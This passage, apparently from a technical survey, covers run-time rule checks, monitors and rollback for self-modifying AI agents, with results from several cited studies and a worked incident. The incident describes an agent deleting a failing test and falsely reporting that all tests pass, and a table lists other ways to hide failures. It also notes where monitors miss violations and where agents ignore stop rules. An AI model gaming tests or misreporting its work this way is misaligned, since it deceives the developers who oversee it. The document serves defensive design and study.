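The theorem predicts the perfect compliance, so the success rates are more informative. They rose a lot for the weak model but only slightly for the strong ones. Claude's gain on the 50 airline tasks was less than one task. On 17 retail tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules, Claude completed the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. The checks made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower on ordinary tasks.

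These results look much better than those in *The Verifier Tax*, where Sah and colleagues found that agents recovered from a blocked action at most 21% of the time, and almost never on complex retail tasks. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but Agent-C may do better partly because it replaces a bad call immediately and uses exact rules, while the reviewer in *The Verifier Tax* was a language model.

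### Simpler rules, longer records and the limits of both

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, if Python code is about to fetch a page from an untrusted website and print it, the system asks the user first. Other responses stop the agent, take a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider can't enforce a hard constraint, because the model still makes the decision. In the paper's tests, AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of risky code. It also stopped every hazardous task given to a robot agent, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

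Like Agent-C, VIGIL checks the whole record, but it uses a language model to translate the written instructions for each tool into formal rules. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 152 runs. It caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs, while AgentSpec caught 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms. Many of these violations involved several steps, which suits VIGIL. The two systems performed almost equally well on a benchmark where a single action usually reveals the violation.

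VIGIL's mistakes show where such checks fail. In one run, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. VIGIL checked only the call to the script, so it missed the violation inside. In another, the language model turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a harmless edit.

Its alerts can also help diagnose why a violation happened. In tests of published tool instructions, some violations came from a missing rule, which calls for a new clause. Some NVIDIA instructions, for example, set no limit on resubmitting failed GPU jobs. In other cases the agent broke an existing rule, which calls for enforcement. Databricks' instructions told agents to stop if a command-line program was out of date, but one agent carried on.

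A run-time check is meant to block every forbidden action, whichever version of the agent is running. This works only if every relevant action goes through the check and the facts it relies on are still true when the action takes effect. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the tools' state between the check and the action. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover the action that followed, and in the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking authority at the moment of the action.

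A proof completed before a program runs can establish more than a run-time check can, for instance that the program always has a permitted next step, but only for code the verifier can handle. Dantas and colleagues note that existing static methods cover only workflows fixed in advance, while run-time guarantees cover one or a few steps. For an agent that keeps rewriting itself, it makes sense to prove properties of the small, stable parts and check the actions of the rest at run time.

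### Making a change reversible before adopting it

If a bad version gets into use, developers need a way back. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, require each change to the harness to come with a tested method of undoing it. A candidate has four parts:

- the change m;
- a program w that records whatever the recovery will need, before the change happens;
- a recovery program u;
- a list of the parts of the harness that the change affects.

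Let s be the harness's state before the change, and r a record of anything the change opened, such as a network connection. Recovery produces

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r),

and ŝ must be equivalent to s. Suppose a change sets a timeout to 60 seconds. The new state contains only the 60, so w has to record that the old value was 30. If there was no timeout before, w records that instead, and u deletes the setting.

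EvoUndo independently works out what the change touched and rejects the candidate if anything is missing from the list. It then applies and undoes the change from many starting states. Recovery must work in all 10 development states and in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets. Passing is evidence that recovery works but doesn't prove it, since even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

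In the main experiment, a language model wrote changes for 600 tasks. Of these, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of the 478 failed the recovery test. The model then had up to four attempts to repair each recovery without altering the change itself. Sah and colleagues varied both the feedback and the set of recovery operations:

| Feedback to the model | Recovered with basic operations | Recovered with extended operations |
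|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault only | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
| Exact location and details | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

The basic operations could restore settings, prompts, tools and the choice of model. They couldn't restore files or the order of processing steps, so retrying wouldn't have fixed most of the failures. More detailed feedback seemed to hurt when the model had the extended operations, but a second model didn't show this effect.

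On 300 new tasks, stricter testing with 20 development states instead of 2 reduced wrongly accepted recoveries from 16.8% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks with an accepted recovery from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Simple snapshots did better than EvoUndo where they were possible. In another test, the harness changed twice and the system had to undo only the first change. When the second change was to a different part of the harness, saving just the affected values worked on all 300 tasks, while EvoUndo worked on 243. When both changes were to the same part, these snapshots worked on 159 tasks and EvoUndo on 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where these snapshots failed. A snapshot of the entire harness always failed, because restoring it erased the second change too. Developers should therefore save the affected values where they can, and use recovery programs for what they can't restore directly.

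Neither method can undo effects on the outside world, such as an email sent to a customer, a published software package or a leaked password. The developers can send a correction, withdraw the package or replace the password, but someone may already have acted on the email or used the password. Such actions therefore need a check before they happen.

### One incident from start to finish

Suppose version 13 of a bug-fixing agent receives a repository in which 49 of 50 tests pass. It deletes `test_refunds.py`, which contains the failing test, and reports that all 49 tests pass. The designers had a hard constraint, "change no test files", with this formula:

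for every test file f in the new repository, f has the same contents as in the old one.

A deleted file isn't in the new repository, so the formula doesn't cover it. The rule that passing tests must keep passing doesn't apply either, because this test was failing.

The trusted layer stops version 13, cancels its permissions and any pending approvals, and saves the repository, the patch and the log. The developers restore version 12, the previous incumbent. Since version 12 passed the same faulty rule, they temporarily block every change to tests and their configuration.

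They also restore the deleted file and search version 13's other patches for missing tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes stopping an event from recovering from it, which requires evidence about the state left behind. If the company released the software without the refund test, some customers may have received the wrong amount, and someone has to find and pay them.

When the developers evaluate the old formula on the saved patch, it is true, so the cause is a missing clause. The quickest repair would be to require that `test_refunds.py` exist, but other ways of getting rid of a failing test would still work:

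| What the next version might do | "`test_refunds.py` must exist" | "Delete no test files" | General clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `test_tax.py` | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tell the test runner to skip the refund test | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Make the program exit before the test runs | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The general clauses are:

1. Every protected file in either repository is in both, with the same contents.
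2. Every test that ran on the old repository also runs on the new one.

Protected files include the tests and the configuration that determines which tests run. A test runner outside the agent checks the second clause. The empty patch is still a safe fallback because it changes no files and removes no tests.

A narrow patch leaves the reward for cheating in place, so a similar violation is likely to follow. Deleting the test raised the pass rate from 98% to 100%, and each trick in the table could do the same. A search for higher scores will favour whichever trick the rules still allow. The developers should therefore also change the score, dividing the number of passes by the original 50 tests. The pass rate is then 98% with or without the deletion.

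Narrow repairs can also damage other behaviour. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), agents proposed fixes for their own failures, and a gate tested the fixes by replaying past cases. Of the 383 fixes it rejected based on these replays, 211 corrected the original failure but made protected behaviour worse, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them. Performance also declined as approved rules accumulated, which is another reason to prefer a general clause to a growing number of patches.

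Before anyone approves the new clauses, the developers try them on good patches and on the tricks in the table. They then recheck version 12 and the rest of the archive. If version 12 once set the test runner to skip a test and version 11 passes every check, version 11 should go into use, even if it fixes fewer bugs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends rolling back in this way to an archived version that passes the current checks, and pausing the agent if none does. Keeping the current version whenever the gate rejects a new one can leave a known failure in use.

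The refund case is no longer secret, so it becomes a visible test. For the held-out set, the developers write new cases that use different projects and different ways to hide a failing test. Once version 11 passes those too, the agent can resume proposing changes. The general clauses then replace the temporary block, and each new candidate must satisfy them before the gate compares its score with version 11's.
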